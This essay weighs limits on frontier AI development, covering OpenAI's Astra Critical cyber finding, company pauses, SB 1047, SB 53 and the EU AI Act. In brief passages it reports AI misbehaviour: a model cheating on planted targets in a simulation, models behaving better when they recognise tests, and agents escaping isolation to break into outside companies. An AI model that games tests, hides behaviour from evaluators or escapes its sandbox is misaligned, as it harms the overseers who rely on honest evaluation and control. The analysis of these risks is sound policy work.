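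OpenAI's staff run automated tests, with pass marks set beforehand, to help judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They treat the score as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people often discover later how to get more out of a model. If the result is unclear, specialists can spend longer probing the model. The scores are only part of the evidence for deciding whether it has reached the threshold.

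Once a model is Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, senior staff appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and he can also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

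OpenAI thus set conditions in advance for stopping but not for starting again. In 2025 it described safeguards for High capabilities and left the standard for Critical capabilities for later. The people who make the decision also run the company, which loses money by stopping. Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must publicly admit doing so, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

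An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this scale helped people think about how dangerous a model was. OpenAI could reply that nobody did anything differently at those levels, but outsiders who hear only about High and Critical get less warning that a model is approaching the point where the company has to stop.

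### What happened when Astra reached the threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Some training and evaluation continued under the stricter controls, according to its 18 August account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

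OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. So the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, all in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. During the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

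In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, but at first it restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, pursued fake targets planted in a simulation to tempt it into cheating in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the requests it doesn't refuse. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran these tests itself, and models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test.

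Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. But the framework called for a "halt" in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI paused only some of its work. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement. OpenAI can argue that in August it only suspected the model was Critical, and that by September it had specified the safeguards. If so, the rule never has to stop all work, provided the company specifies the missing safeguards before it confirms that a model is Critical.

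OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That month the Financial Times reported that the company had dissolved the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Outsiders have little way to tell whether the reorganisation weakened the limit.

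### Promises and pauses

Earlier limits were vaguer. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on safeguards for recombinant DNA in 1975. The researchers drew up 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that AI that improves itself should be strictly controlled. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk all signed. The biologists had sorted experiments by danger, and a public funder soon enforced their rules. The AI principles had no thresholds, tests or enforcer, so nobody could show that a signatory had broken them. By 2026 Coxon was describing the pressure to cut corners as a normal part of the race.

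In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if the companies refused. The companies did not pause, and no government made them. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company the same year.

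Anthropic had gone further than most in its own rules. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones lead AI development. That may be true, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023. A promise to stop is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic gave up its promise as competition intensified.

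Companies nevertheless held back several times later that year.

| When in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's early test results |
| September | OpenAI: wide access to Astra's advanced cyber functions | The Critical finding |
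| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security incidents, one involving an agent that reached an outside chatbot |
| Autumn | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not yet meet its safety standards |
| November | Anthropic: first stage of training its next model, until January | Time to improve security and alignment |

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gave OpenAI's reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also introduced a safety review before each stage of a model's development. Only the measures that followed from Astra's test results depended much on a threshold set in advance. In the other cases, executives decided to stop after something had gone wrong or because they wanted more time.

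Anthropic's record that year makes it hard to classify as either a careful or a careless company. In August it said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, nine months after dropping its promise, it delayed training by at least six weeks, though no specific incident had prompted the delay.

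Amodei called the six-week delay a substantial concession. He said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks, it would lose 12 to 23 per cent of a lead that size. The real loss is probably smaller, because only the first stage of training is delayed. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading is poor evidence of how much a delay hurts a company.

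These pauses show that some restraint is possible despite competition, but not that companies would accept a year's delay or stop if they believed a rival was about to overtake them.

### Requests for stronger limits

People outside the companies have asked for much more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The prohibition would not cover current AI products, so much of the usual objection about lost benefits doesn't apply. But a regulator would have to decide which experiments count as developing superintelligence, and a company can approach it through many ordinary improvements.

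In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies addressed the speed of AI development in a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of its list of signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Because a slowdown would interrupt the signatories' own work, they are harder to dismiss as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

Amodei used almost the same title for his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for independent evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, coordination between companies and governments on the pace of development, and international cooperation. In a second part, published in November and covered in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), he asked for legislation that would let authorities block the training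 or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

One of his proposals would slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Even if training took no time, the loop could repeat only four to six times a year. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would allow 26 repetitions a year. The proposal's effect depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable, since a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

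Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal within hours. They want shared standards to limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with the limit rising as confidence in safety methods grows. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand what it was doing. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

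They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gives to each word that actually comes next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so better models score lower. The measure is convenient because it changes smoothly as models improve. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

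### From SB 1047 to the EU's powers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made some of these ideas law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

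Many opponents objected that these harms were hypothetical. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones such as misinformation and discrimination. A harm can be hypothetical because it has not happened yet, or because nobody has good evidence that it could. In 2024 none of the harms the bill covered had happened, but most nuclear plants have never had a meltdown either. The lack of good evidence was a fair complaint about some of the harms, though it has become weaker since AI agents broke into real companies. None of those incidents came close to causing $500 million in damage.

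Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly to a rule based on a model's size and cost, but wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, sets no threshold at which a company must stop. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. This gives promises like OpenAI's some legal force, but a company can still rewrite a rule that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

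The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test such models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers allow a public authority, for the first time, to enforce a limit on a leading model without the developer's consent. A code of practice explains how companies can meet the duties. METR (2025) wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the code, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published an explanation of how its practices fit both the code and the Californian law.

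In the United States, the rules still come mainly from the states, and Illinois legislators have taken up their own bill, SB 315. In June 2026, Amodei said that many safety advocates had asked only for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, because nothing more had seemed possible. He no longer thought these were enough. He wanted compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes.

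### Rules built on mistaken assumptions

Anyone who writes a rule before the harm appears has to guess what the harm will look like, and the Collingridge dilemma suggests that the guess will often be wrong. SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to assess a model's dangers before using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. In July 2026 the danger arose during an evaluation, so the assessment would have come too late, although the bill's requirements for security and a shutdown procedure would already have applied.

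OpenAI also misjudged the order of events. In April 2025 it moved the ability to act alone over long periods to a list of risks that it would study but monitor less strictly, because it thought the threat was not well enough understood. Fifteen months later, its agents were acting alone for days. The April document also warned that a model able to bypass its isolation and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk, yet the company failed to extend its monitoring to all the training and testing in which models used tools.

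Defenders of early limits can answer that legislators and companies should write rules they can revise. But a rule that a company can revise won't restrain it when stopping becomes expensive, as Anthropic's withdrawn promise illustrates, and a mistaken rule that only a legislature can revise may last for years. It would be better for the legislature to impose a lasting duty, such as independent testing before release, and for a regulator to update the tests and thresholds. Regulators can also make mistakes or come to depend on the companies for expertise, but they can correct a threshold much faster than a legislature can.

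### Large firms and lost benefits

Rules can also protect the companies that help to write them from smaller competitors. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. A company with revenue of $7 billion would spend 0.07 per cent of its revenue on the audit, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 10 per cent. Critics raised this concern about Amodei's September essay.

A legislature can exempt small companies, as California did in SB 53, but the exemption also covers a small company with an unusually dangerous model, which is close to Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. Basing the rule on tested capability avoids some of this problem. A company could stop after a cheap preliminary test if its model cannot plausibly attack a hardened computer system, but should face limits, whatever its size, if the model can. Some safety costs also grow with a company's activity. OpenAI estimates that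 its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a burden on large and small developers alike.

Limits also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The skill that lets a model attack a hospital's network can also help the hospital's staff find flaws before attackers do. If defenders have to wait for access while attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, the limit makes the hospital less safe.

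OpenAI responded by giving some testers early access and then expanding it to defenders. This reduces the loss, although the company has to choose whom to trust. A restriction on release can be lifted in stages as evidence arrives, but a ban on a line of research prevents people from finding many of the benefits.

### Rivals who carry on

The hardest objection to answer is that a limit binds only those who accept it. Amodei himself calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the limit may increase the danger.

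An example shows why voluntary limits are fragile. Suppose two companies each gain 4 if both delay a risky training run, and 0 if neither does. If only one delays, it loses 8 and its rival gains 7. Each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does, so neither delays, although both would be better off if both did. Suppose a law then imposes a fine of 10 for carrying on. If its rival delays, a company now gets 4 by delaying and −3 by carrying on, and if its rival carries on, it gets −8 by delaying and −10 by carrying on, so both delay.

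A national law can change the incentives in this way for companies in one country. Altman and Amodei both say they want common rules, and Altman said so even when announcing that OpenAI would slow down alone. But an American law could not impose fines on a Chinese laboratory. An international limit on training would need a way to detect violations that governments trusted enough to give up a possible military advantage.

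The argument about rivals is much weaker against some other limits. When a government requires better isolation of models during testing, it reduces the chance that its own companies will cause an accident, whatever happens abroad. It can also forbid a dangerous use at home without an international agreement. A country with a lead loses little from a short delay, though a long one could use up the lead. The argument is therefore strongest against long, absolute bans on training, and Anthropic was too hasty if it thought the argument ruled out every unilateral pause.

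### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the assumptions behind many of these limits. They expect AI to change the world over decades, about as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt new methods. They do not think a more intelligent system automatically gains more power, because people decide what it may do and can apply the audits, monitoring and fail-safes they already use with other dangerous technology.

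They also argued that restrictions can make society more fragile. If governments try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, they have to police a technology that becomes cheaper every year. Everyone also comes to depend on a few similar models, so one flaw can affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover when something goes wrong. They recommended stronger defences against cyberattacks, better technical expertise in government, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They put the main defences outside the model because a model often lacks information about the purpose of a request, such as whether an email is for advertising or fraud.

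Their case is persuasive for many kinds of misuse, and most of their recommendations would be worth following whether or not AI turned out to be normal. The attack on Hugging Face also fits part of their case, since the company locked out the remaining intruders and the known damage was small.

But slow adoption by offices and hospitals offered no protection against this attack, because the agents reached an outside company before any customer had adopted them. Resilience also requires that people survive the failure and can recover from it. Someone who thinks there is a real chance of an irreversible loss of control can accept every measure on Narayanan and Kapoor's list and still want to limit the systems that might cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that drastic limits based on such a fear do damage if the fear is mistaken, so the disagreement again depends on how likely the catastrophe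 is.

### Limits that hold up against the objections

The strongest case is for rules on how companies train and test powerful models. OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models with no live connection to the internet. A government could require this without forecasting when superintelligence will arrive, and little would be lost if the danger turned out to be small. The government would still have to check that the isolation works, because the agents in July were also supposed to be isolated.

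Conditional limits on release are also defensible, especially if an outside body runs the decisive tests and the developer must say in advance what evidence would let it proceed. OpenAI's Critical threshold worked well as an alarm but less well as a limit, because the company had not settled the conditions for restarting in advance and later judged for itself whether it had met them.

Longer pauses in training are harder to defend. A delay of several weeks to repair a known weakness needs little further justification. A pause of years requires rivals to take part, a way to check that they do, and a plan for using the time. Given the present evidence, a general ban on AI research would give up too much. The narrower ban on superintelligence would give up less, but its supporters still need a test for what it forbids and an agreement that includes China.
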